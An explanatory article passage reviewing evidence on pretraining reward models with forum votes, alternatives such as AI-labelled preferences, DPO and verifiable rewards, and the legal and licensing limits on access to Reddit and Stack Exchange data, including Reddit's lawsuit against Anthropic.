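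Anthropic probably had enough votes in 2021 to get most of this benefit. The Qwen team fine-tuned versions of the larger model that had trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Much of the gain had appeared by 5 million pairs, slightly fewer than Anthropic had from Stack Exchange. Training on more pairs helped most consistently on questions that have a correct answer.

### An assistant trained with and without PMP

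The Qwen team also ran the reinforcement learning experiment missing from Anthropic's papers. It took two 72-billion-parameter preference models, only one of which had been trained on forum votes, and fine-tuned both on in-house preference comparisons. It then used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

| Test | Without PMP | With PMP | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house, code | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
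| In-house, following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| In-house, creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| In-house, mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| In-house, open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 | 2.1 |

The paper's summary lists gains of 4% to 8% on the in-house tests, but only three of the five gains fell in that range. Every score rose, though the difference on AlpacaEval was negligible. Some scores rose more than the accuracy tests would suggest for a 72-billion-parameter preference model. These results make it hard to argue that developers were right to pass over PMP because it didn't work.

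These results come from one run of each kind, and the in-house tests follow Arena-Hard's method, so an AI judge decided which assistant was better. The team doesn't report the number of in-house comparisons, so it is unclear whether the gains came despite plentiful data or because data was scarce. It describes the run as part of Qwen's internal pipeline but doesn't name a released assistant trained this way. It also argues that automatic checks now do much of what the preference model did in subjects like code and mathematics, although PMP helped most with code here.

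Two months later, in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several preference models to train four open assistants and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Among the conventional preference models, the one from *WorldPM* produced the highest average for all four assistants, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. But it was almost three times the size of its nearest rival, so PMP may not account for all of its lead. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because three researchers worked on both papers.

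### Differences from Anthropic's recipe

The Qwen team describes the method that Anthropic called ranked preference modeling, which has no GOOD and BAD labels, although the team writes that it kept Anthropic's "binary preference modeling". The larger study therefore left out the binary version, which had done better in 2021.

The loss stated in *WorldPM* also omits language modelling on the better text, leaving only the preference term. This omission may be more serious than the first, because in Anthropic's ablation, PMP without the language modelling term helped when there were few purpose-made comparisons but did harm when there were more.

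The Qwen results partly contradict this, since the average gain was positive even with 800,000 comparisons. The preference loss might have failed in 2021 and worked in 2025 for at least two reasons. Anthropic ran its ablation on Reddit pairs, which the Qwen team found to be much worse than Stack Exchange pairs. It also had only 1.1 million of them. The later experiments found that models relied on length, as Anthropic had suspected, and that this reliance declined gradually over 15 million pairs, so a model would still have relied on length heavily after 1.1 million.

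A weaker form of the 2021 pattern also appears in the later results. PMP lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one of the 18 tests with 7,000 comparisons, on five with 100,000, and on seven with 800,000. The language-modelling term might have prevented some of these losses, in which case the Qwen experiments underestimate what Anthropic's full recipe can do with plentiful data. One extra run with the term added would have largely answered this question.

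The closest available substitute for a test of the language-modelling term on forum votes is *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which tested the term on fewer than 200,000 ordinary comparisons. The researchers trained a preference model on general comparisons first and then on specialised ones, such as a preference for answers in the style of a business manager. Adding the term to the first stage made the model less accurate on general preferences, and accuracy fell further as they gave the term more weight. But the model then kept more of its general ability through the second stage, although it was slightly less accurate on specialised preferences.

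Cheng and colleagues also found that training Meta's Llama on Anthropic's public comparisons before the specialised pairs raised its accuracy on those pairs from 77.9% to 83.1%, even though there were about 49,000 of them to learn from. Adding two more general datasets to this first stage gave a slightly lower accuracy of 82.2%. A preliminary stage can therefore help without millions of pairs if its data is close enough to the final task, which agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about the ideal data for PMP.

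### Pretraining on other signals

Since 2025, several teams have pretrained preference models on something other than forum votes. Dou and colleagues, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, trained theirs to recognise which language model had written a text. They call the method POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning (in reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained).

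For each prompt, they took two responses from one language model, A₁ and A₂, and a third, B, from another. The preference model reads A₁ as a reference and scores the other two against it. The loss is the usual one:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(A₁, B) − r(A₁, A₂)))

The loss is small when the model gives the higher score to A₂, which has the same author as the reference. Nobody has to judge which response is better, so the supply of training data is limited only by how much text can be generated. This extends the variant of PMP that Anthropic tried in 2021, in which the model learned to tell human comments from machine-written ones.

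A second stage teaches the model what people want, since recognising an author doesn't require judging quality. Annotators rank three responses to the same prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the preference model learns to score the second above the third. During reinforcement learning, somebody has to supply a good reference answer for every prompt, and the assistant gets more reward the closer its response comes to that answer.

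The researchers trained versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. These are the average results over 20 benchmarks when different preference models trained InternLM3-8B, one of the four assistants:

| Preference model | Assistant's average score |
| --- | --- |
| None (the assistant before reinforcement learning) | 56.5 |
| Forum votes, 72 billion parameters | 60.5 |
| POLAR, 7 billion | 63.2 |
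| The same without pretraining | 60.8 |
| The same without pretraining or reference answers | 59.7 |

POLAR beat the model trained on forum votes with a tenth as many parameters, including for the other three assistants. This doesn't show that authorship is a better signal than votes, because the 7-billion-parameter model had already matched the votes model without any pretraining, thanks to its reference answers and its own fine-tuning data. A fair comparison would pretrain one copy of the same network on votes and another on authorship, then treat both identically.

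The effect of pretraining is clearer because the researchers removed only that stage. Pretraining added 2.4 points for the larger version and about 3 for the smaller. Imitating the reference answers directly did not improve this assistant, so access to good answers alone doesn't explain the gains.

The versions without preference model pretraining (PMP) predicted people's choices about as accurately as expected of a good preference model, but they fell behind when used to train an assistant. The accuracy tests that Anthropic relied on in 2021 may therefore have undervalued PMP.

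*GRAM* (2025) also trains on unlabelled text before the human comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary preference model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead focused on selecting better comparisons. A preference model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined did no better than one trained on its curated mixture. It adopted a batch size of 10,240 from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. This may be *WorldPM*, whose first author is named Wang and which used batches of about 10,000.

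*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) applied a similar idea to images. The researchers altered captions from the web and trained a small scoring layer on top of an existing model to prefer the originals. Anthropic's Wikipedia pairs were similar, but their altered versions came from vandals instead of researchers. The layer has only a few thousand parameters and needed about a thousandth of the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, yet it matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks.

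The choice of alterations mattered more than those benchmarks showed. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the altered captions tied on the main benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at detecting descriptions of things not in the picture. When the researchers retrained the scoring layer on the assistant's own outputs, labelled by an automatic check, it scored lower on every preference model benchmark but made the assistant invent fewer details.

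## Trials of AI labels and other substitutes

An AI judge can label any pair of texts, whereas forum votes cover only what people happened to ask and answer online. A developer can take prompts like those its users send, have its own assistant write two responses to each, and ask a language model which is better. AI judges could therefore help produce many pairs that closely resemble the final comparisons, the kind of data that Askell and colleagues had considered ideal for PMP but scarce.

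### How an AI judge labels a pair

In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make all the comparisons for harmlessness. The labelling worked as follows:

1. An assistant wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour.
2. The judge, another language model, received the conversation, a written principle and the two responses, marked A and B. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
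3. The text stopped just before the answer, and the researchers recorded the probabilities that the judge assigned to A and to B.
4. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1 and used them as the label.

The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair, which made the preference model more robust than using the same principle throughout.

A label of this kind is called a soft label because it can take any value between 0 and 1. If p is the judge's probability for A, and P is the probability that the preference model's scores imply, the loss is

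loss = −p × log(P) − (1 − p) × log(1 − P), with P = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A human choice corresponds to a p of 1 or 0, which gives the ordinary preference loss. With a soft label, the loss is smallest when P equals p. A label of 0.6 therefore trains the model to score A higher by exactly ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a label of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss. Soft labels gave much better results than rounding the judge's answers to 0 or 1.

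Bai and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning before it answered. This made large judges considerably more accurate, but the judge usually named one of the responses at the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results, but this remedy is crude because probabilities of 0.61 and 0.99 both become 0.6.

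Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison somewhat favored the AI labels. Anthropic's earlier workers had often rewarded evasive answers, while the workers in this test were told to prefer responses that explained their objections, so the human-labelled assistant was judged by a standard it hadn't been trained on. The AI-labelled assistant had also been through an additional supervised stage. The result is better evidence of how easily a developer can revise a standard than of how good AI labels are, since rewriting a principle takes minutes and relabelling tens of thousands of pairs by hand takes months.

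### AI labels against human labels

Nine months later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared the two kinds of label directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human comparisons of summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies, and had the language model PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. For each task they trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a smaller assistant with reinforcement learning. People then judged the responses. The table shows how often they preferred the new assistant to its starting version on summaries and helpful replies, and how many responses they considered harmless on the harmlessness task.

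| Task | Human labels | AI labels | Human labels, corrected for length | AI labels, corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 73% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies | 64% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies | 76% | 88% | 78% | 91% |

In head-to-head comparisons, people chose the summaries of the assistant trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses. If those sets were split equally among the three tasks, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of 20 or 30 Elo points could have gone undetected.

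The preference models trained on AI labels were less accurate at predicting human choices on all three tasks, by 2 to 8 points, but the resulting assistants were no worse. Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of prompting the judge on summaries. The prompt that produced the less accurate preference model (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the better assistant, whose summaries people preferred 59% of the time. As in the POLAR experiments, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of the assistant's quality.

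Google's researchers also tried the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes. After they corrected for length, neither the voters' choices nor the AI judge's labels produced an assistant meaningfully better than its starting version. Because this is close to a direct comparison of forum votes with AI labels on the same pairs, the problem may lie more in the texts than in the voters' judgements. Comparing two Reddit comments may reveal little about how an assistant should answer, whether a person or an AI does it. But the researchers give no figures for this test, and they used the votes as final training data rather than for PMP.

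AI labels match human labels closely only when the judge is a capable model. PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, about as often as people agree with each other, while the smallest version agreed on 62.7%. Still, an assistant trained on the smallest version's labels beat the model it started from 68% of the time. Training on AI and human labels together did no better than training on human labels alone.

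Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, based on GPT-4's prices at the time, and that a human label cost $0.67. Their estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling. The difference has since grown. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than $0.01.

### UltraFeedback

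For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues created new pairs instead of relabelling existing ones, as Google's trial had. They collected about 64,000 prompts and got answers to each from four models in a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a written reason for every score. This produced about 340,000 pairs.

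The researchers trained preference models on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tested them on human choices. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Anthropic helpfulness | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford Reddit votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| AI labels, human comparisons and Reddit votes | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |

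Accuracy rose on tests drawn from the same three sources as the extra data. On WebGPT, which neither model had trained on, the extra data made almost no difference. The model seems to have learned the preferences of particular groups of people from the human comparisons and votes, and little that carried over to another group.

The model trained only on AI labels also predicted 68.4% of Reddit votes, although it was trained on none. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker in Meta's earlier test of SteamSHP-XL, which was trained partly on Reddit votes. The models differ in size, so this comparison is rough. Cui and colleagues' own figures for SteamSHP are also doubtful, since they report 51.6% on the Stanford votes, where Meta had measured 75.7%.

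Reinforcement learning against the preference model trained on all the data raised an assistant's average win rate on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and had also labelled much of the training data, so the researchers had people check 266 of the comparisons. On that sample, the average win rate was 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. Although these averages are close, people gave the assistant a win rate 11 points higher than GPT-4 did on one benchmark and 15 points lower on another.

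Forum votes and AI labels were partly complementary, at least in subjects where one answer is correct. *WorldPM* used UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, as its 100,000-pair fine-tuning collection. PMP on votes before this fine-tuning still raised the largest model's accuracy from 72.8% to 78.2% on competition mathematics and from 67.3% to 70.2% on code, so the votes taught the model something that the AI labels did not.

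### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Experts have checked AI labels in at least one specialised field. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two psychotherapists compared 200 pairs of responses to people seeking counselling. One agreed with the AI label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. They agreed with each other on 87%. These rates are unusually high for preference data, so many of the pairs may have been easy to judge.

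A language model can also supply labels without writing an answer. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gets labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers used the probe on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and had people judge the resulting assistants in a small trial. With a training algorithm called IPO, the assistant trained on probe labels beat one trained on 50,000 original human labels 76.2% of the time. With direct preference optimisation, a related method, the assistant trained on probe labels did worse than the one trained on human labels. Because the result depended on the training method, any general conclusion from a trial that used only one method is weaker.

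Some teams now train an assistant without collecting any new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, but not its preference labels, in reinforcement learning. All the rewards come from an open 8-billion-parameter preference model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. A team that can download a good preference model has little reason to add a preference model pretraining stage, even if it would help.

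### Judges that reason, and rubrics

According to Lambert, AI judges now commonly explain their reasoning before they choose. This helped only slightly in Google's trial. It raised the judge's agreement with people by about 1 percentage point on all three tasks when the instructions were brief, but with detailed instructions it helped only on summaries. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

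A rubric makes the judge's task more specific. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of requirements, often with weights, and the judge decides which ones the response meets. In a simple version,

reward = total weight of the requirements met / total weight of all requirements

Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, each from a different culture. The rubric's requirements include naming exactly five artefacts (weight 3) and giving each a different origin (weight 2). If these were the only requirements, a response that met the first but not the second would score 0.6. Unlike a preference model, a rubric needs no training pairs. Lambert regards the improvements from training on rubrics as well established in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

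*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method that also writes a separate reward for each prompt. Four AI judges and a group of people compared the trained assistant with its starting version without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the AI judges preferred the trained assistant in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting version in 13.3%, while the people preferred them in 50.7% and 8.7%. Most of the difference in win rates comes from the people declaring more ties. When ties are excluded, the trained assistant won about 83% of comparisons according to the AI judges and 85% according to the people. The human evaluators were not experts, and the paper describes the test as a diagnostic check.

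### Faults of AI judges and how far corrections work

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel out as a developer collects more labels, but bias does not. If people each pick the better response 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three people is right about 72% of the time. Asking one AI judge three times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

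The easiest bias to correct is a judge's preference for the response in one position. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of the pairs, and the smallest version did so for 56%. Averaging the two results largely removes the bias, but it doubles the computation per label. Pairs for which the judge chose the same position both times also end up with labels near 0.5, which carry almost no information about which response is better.

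Length is harder to deal with. In Google's trial, the assistants trained on human and AI labels wrote summaries averaging 161 and 164 characters, against 132 for the starting version. A statistical correction for length, made after the trial, reduced both win rates by 12 points. AI labels therefore encouraged longer summaries about as much as human labels did, so at least in this case the problem wasn't specific to AI judges. The researchers cautioned that the correction depends on modelling the effect of length accurately.

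Correcting for response length can reverse a conclusion about whether PMP helps, and so could change a developer's decision to use it. *WorldPM* reports AlpacaEval results with and without this correction. After fine-tuning on 800,000 comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.3 points lower with PMP in the uncorrected results, but the corrected results show no loss. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the uncorrected results show a gain of 0.8 points from PMP, while the corrected results show a loss of 1.4.

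*Rufus-Air* corrected for the bias during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the response's length. This discourages padding but also penalises answers that are long for good reason. Cui and colleagues instead tried to prevent the bias by including strong and weak models from the same families among their 17 models, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad responses. They don't report a test of how much this helped.

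Studies cited by Lambert have found that AI judges also tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models. This bias could have affected UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 graded some of its own responses. A second judge from another developer is a useful check, but not a substitute for people. On the 266 comparisons that people checked, Anthropic's Claude 3 gave the UltraFeedback assistant an average win rate of 76.1%, even further from the human figure than GPT-4's. Developers have also released models trained as judges, but Lambert finds few of them in documented recipes and thinks that leading general models are usually good enough.

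When Anthropic trained its constitutional assistants for too long, they responded harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurances to most of their replies. Rewording the principles to discourage this behavior seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading the responses.

### Training without a preference model

AI labels changed where preference pairs came from, but most developers still trained a preference model on those pairs, and PMP could in principle improve that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning.

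DPO starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the preference score r minus λ times the drift from the starting model. Let π_start(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y for a certain prompt. The assistant that achieves the goal exactly gives the response the probability

π(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is a constant for the prompt that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. A high score multiplies a response's original probability, and a small λ makes the effect stronger. Calculating Z would require adding up over every possible response, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

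r(y) = λ × log(π(y) / π_start(y)) + λ × log Z

The preference loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with Z is the same in both, so it cancels out. If s(y) stands for λ × log(π(y)/π_start(y)), the loss becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_good))

This is the ordinary preference loss, with the assistant's own probabilities in place of a preference model's scores. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has quadrupled the probability of the good response and halved that of the bad one. Then s_good is about 0.14 and s_bad is about −0.07, which implies a 55% chance that people prefer the good response.

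DPO has no separate preference model for PMP to improve. A developer could apply DPO directly to forum pairs, but this would train the assistant to write forum answers, not just to judge them. When the responses in a dataset came from a different source than the model being trained, Rafailov and colleagues first train the model to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data. With forum votes, the model would imitate the winning forum answers, which would bring back the weakness of supervised fine-tuning that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

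In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Later evidence is more mixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPO as simpler and often strong, but says that carefully tuned reinforcement learning can do better on harder preference data. A preference model can also score new responses as the assistant changes, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set. The *Rufus-Air* team chose reinforcement learning over DPO for this reason.

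Lee and colleagues removed the preference model in another way, by using a small version of PaLM 2 as a judge during reinforcement learning. It rated each response from 1 to 10, and the rating served as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from an assistant trained with a preference model that had learned from the same judge. The judge has to run throughout training, but it can assess the assistant's latest responses without anyone collecting labels or retraining a preference model.

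### Automatic checks

The reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer can be 1 if the assistant's final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for a program can depend on whether it passes a set of tests. Lambert's RLHF Book traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024, and credits the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making the method popular.

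An automatic check is more reliable than a preference model on these tasks. Even with PMP and 800,000 comparisons, the largest model in *WorldPM* picked the correct answer in only 83% of pairs on a set of competition problems. A check against the right answer makes almost no such errors, and an assistant can't raise its score through length or formatting. The check can still reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and a program that passes every test may still fail in use.

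The Qwen team says that signals other than preference models now cover most objective tasks. In its account, rules check mathematics and code, retrieved documents are increasingly used to check factual accuracy, and reference answers help where they exist. The team considers preference models indispensable only for subjective qualities, which are hard to define with rules. For these, it expects better annotation to help more than additional pretraining data.

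This conclusion weakens the case for preference model pretraining (PMP), because automatic checks replaced preference models in many of the areas where PMP was most useful. But it doesn't make PMP redundant, since the team's assistant had also improved in creative writing and following instructions.

### Did the substitutes arrive in time?

AI labels, DPO and verifiable rewards came too late to explain why the first industry recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT, left out PMP. OpenAI published it in March 2022, nine months before *Constitutional AI* and more than a year before DPO. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, AI judging became reliable with models of GPT-4's class, which became available in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 recipe of July 2023 still relied mainly on human comparisons and forum votes, and verifiable rewards became common even later. Anthropic did not immediately replace PMP with AI labels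 either, and probably used both in *Constitutional AI*.

The substitutes better explain why developers did not take up PMP later. The *WorldPM* results for its largest model are consistent with an estimate that 15 million votes were as useful as about 400,000 purpose-made comparisons. The table shows the cost of labeling that many pairs at the prices Lee and colleagues give for 2023 and Lambert gives for 2026.

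| Labels | Cost per pair | Cost of 400,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, 2023 | $0.67 | $268,000 |
| AI, 2023 | $0.06 | $24,000 |
| Human, 2026 | $1 or more | $400,000 or more |
| AI, 2026 | Less than $0.01 | Less than $4,000 |

The estimate of 400,000 is rough and the costs leave out generating the responses, but the difference is large enough to matter. When people were the only source of reliable labels, free votes could have saved a developer hundreds of thousands of dollars. By 2026, a developer could buy the same number of AI labels for less than it would cost to pay an engineer to collect and clean the votes.

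This calculation assumes that an AI label is as useful as a comparison in the *WorldPM* experiments, which may not be true. According to Lambert, leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they evidently see a difference. A proper test would give two teams the same language model and budget. One team would spend the budget on PMP with forum votes and the other on AI labels, and both would then fine-tune on the same human comparisons and train an assistant. Google's trial compared AI labels with human ones, and the Qwen team compared models with and without PMP, but neither tested PMP against AI labels at equal cost.

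## Records of access to forum votes

Forum votes can replace paid comparisons only if a developer can get them. In 2021 this was easy, and Askell and colleagues downloaded three free collections. Stack Exchange uploaded a copy of its sites, known as the data dump, to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Pushshift, an independent project, collected Reddit's posts and comments for researchers. Wikipedia published its edit history, and still does. The Stack Exchange and Reddit files included vote totals, but both companies have since restricted access, largely to make AI developers pay.

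### Reddit's charges and Pushshift

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API, the interface through which other software reads the site. From July, the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Reddit also cut off Pushshift's access in May and later restored it only for use by the site's volunteer moderators.

The API's price alone would not have stopped anyone from doing PMP, since collecting Anthropic's 1.1 million training pairs would have cost about $260. Anthropic took one pair of comments from each post, and a single request returns a post with many of its comments, so this would have taken about 1.1 million requests. A bigger problem is that the API lists only about the latest thousand posts in each forum, so a developer can't use it to collect years of old discussions.

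Getting permission is the other obstacle. According to Reddit's court filing *Motion to Remand* (2025), the site's user agreement forbids commercially exploiting or scraping (automatically copying) the site's content without written consent.

Researchers still managed to use Reddit votes. Kumar and colleagues published their 1.37 million pairs in 2024, and the Qwen team trained on 800,000 in 2025. Old copies of Pushshift's files still circulated, although using one would be legally riskier for a large company than for a university group.

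### The Stack Exchange dump

Stack Exchange first stopped its uploads in the spring of 2023. When users asked about the missing June file, chief technology officer Jody Bailey said the company wanted "guardrails" against organisations that profit from the community's work, as DevClass (2023) reported. The uploads resumed on 14 June after protests, according to *Stack Exchange*, a page by Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites.

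The lasting change came in July 2024, when the company stopped uploading the files to the Internet Archive and moved them to its own sites. Users must now log in and download each site's file separately. In an announcement quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process*, the company described this as partly an attempt to put "commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers".

Users must also accept a condition before downloading the data. An early version allowed only non-commercial use. heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024) reports a version that instead limits the file to the user's own purposes and to projects that don't include training a large language model. This probably rules out PMP, since preference models are language models. But the only stated penalty is losing access to future files, and it applies to people who pass the data on for such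 training.

It is also unclear whether the company can impose this condition. Users contribute their posts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the writers and use the same licence. The licence forbids adding further restrictions, as users pointed out when the company announced the change.

Volunteers have continued to publish the files without the condition. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) contains about 92 gigabytes covering the period up to the end of 2025, and a later *Stack Exchange data dump* runs to March 2026. The volunteers report that the company began planting false entries in its official files in June 2025, and they keep a list of ways to remove them. They had found no false entries in the December file when they released it. Planted entries would matter little for PMP unless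 there were very many.

The official files are also still available. Mendhak (2026), a programmer, loaded the file for Stack Overflow, a programming site and the largest in the network, into a database. *We should probably start taking backups of Stack Overflow* reports that the file holds more than 60 million questions and answers but is only about 70 gigabytes when compressed. A developer can therefore still get the site's votes in an afternoon or so, and the restrictions mainly create legal uncertainty.

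The dump gives each answer's vote total and records which answer the asker accepted, so it contains every input to Anthropic's scoring formula. The licence notice refers to items with authors and editors, and a vote total has neither. Copyright may not protect vote totals, since they are facts about how people voted. The company's download condition covers the whole file, including the votes.

### Licensing deals

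Companies can pay for clearer permission. Stack Overflow announced partnerships with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI that May. Reddit has also licensed its data to both companies, and Google reportedly pays it $60 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*.

The contracts are not public, and descriptions of them don't specify whether they cover votes. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025), for example, reports that Reddit's licensees pay to train on its users' public commentary. But the deals probably include votes, because the sites' APIs normally supply them. OpenAI's deal gives it access to Stack Overflow's API, according to The Verge's *Stack Overflow is feeding programmers' answers to AI*, and that API normally returns an answer's score with its text. Reddit's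 API does the same for comments. A licence could still restrict how a company uses the scores.

Reddit requires its licensees to connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post or comment, and then to delete their copies. This would slightly complicate PMP because, although a developer could easily remove the affected pairs from its dataset, a preference model already trained on them would still reflect them. Since PMP takes little computation compared with ordinary pretraining, the developer could periodically repeat it on the remaining pairs.

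Such a licence would not be worth buying for PMP alone. At $1 each, $60 million would pay for 60 million human comparisons a year, far more than the 400,000 or so that PMP on the better Stack Exchange votes might replace. But a company that already has a licence for other reasons can use the votes at little extra cost.

Google and OpenAI would therefore be the best test of whether loss of access kept developers from using PMP. If it did, they should have been freer than their competitors to use the technique after 2024. Neither company has published enough about its recent preference models to show whether it used PMP.

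### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

Anthropic has no such licence from Reddit, which sued it in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025. Reddit alleges that Anthropic used bots to copy Reddit users' posts and has trained Claude on them without permission since December 2021. In July 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had blocked its web crawler from Reddit since mid-May. Reddit says it logged more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months.

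The complaint makes five claims under California law:

- Anthropic broke the user agreement.
- It enriched itself unjustly.
- It interfered with Reddit's servers, which the law calls trespass to chattels.
- It interfered with Reddit's agreements with its users, for example by having no way to honour their deletions.
- It competed unfairly.

Reddit is suing Anthropic for damages, Anthropic's profits from Reddit's data, and an order to stop Anthropic from using the data. According to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*, Reddit also wants any technology derived from its content withdrawn from commercial use, which could include Claude. The lawsuit does not claim copyright infringement.

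Reddit uses Anthropic's 2021 paper as evidence in the case. Its motion includes the paper's statement that training on public preference data, including Reddit comments, reduces the number of purpose-made comparisons a model needs. Reddit also cites the list of recommended subreddits, the 1.1 million pairs, and the rule that the comment with more upvotes counts as better. But none of the five claims is specifically about PMP or votes. Reddit could have made the same claims if Anthropic had used the comments only for ordinary language-model pretraining.

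The paper also doesn't fully support some of these claims. Reddit's contract claim is that Anthropic accepted the user agreement each time its bots visited the site, but Askell and colleagues state that they used Pushshift's archive, which they could download without visiting Reddit. Reddit may have evidence of visits in 2021 from other sources. Reddit also writes that the researchers explained that upvotes make its content ideal for training AI, but in the passage it cites, they describe only how they labelled the pairs.

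Anthropic said that it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court (2)* (2025), its main legal argument has been that Reddit is making a copyright claim under other names because it doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. If federal copyright law displaced the state claims, Reddit would have little left to sue over. Anthropic could also answer a copyright claim by arguing that training is fair use, a defence that doesn't apply to breach of contract. In 2023, it told the US Copyright Office that its use of training material was lawful.

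So far, this argument has mostly failed. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, and mediation in August did not settle it. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court because every claim involved something beyond copying, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* by Rijo (2026). She wrote in her order that Anthropic is bound by the user agreement, but she based this on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer in detail.

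In September 2026, a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's request to dismiss Reddit's suit (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*). The claims about the contract, interference with users' agreements and unfair competition survived. Anthropic partly succeeded against the unjust enrichment and trespass claims, which Reddit may amend, according to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026). The case was still pending, and no court had decided whether Anthropic was liable.

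The contract claim matters for votes in particular because a site that can't stop a company under copyright law from using its vote totals might still be able to do so under its user agreement. If Reddit wins on this claim, other forums will have a stronger basis for restricting the use of their votes as well as their text.

The lawsuit may also affect what developers publish. Anthropic's description of its forum data became evidence against it three and a half years later, so other companies now have a reason to leave out such details. If a recipe published after June 2025 doesn't mention forum votes, that is weaker evidence that the developer didn't use them than the same omission would have been in 2022.

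### Fewer new questions

The supply of new votes has also shrunk because programmers increasingly ask AI assistants instead of Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow received roughly 100,000 new questions a month in late 2022 and 25,000 a month at the end of 2024, according to Stack Exchange's public query tool. By the end of 2025, it received a few thousand a month.

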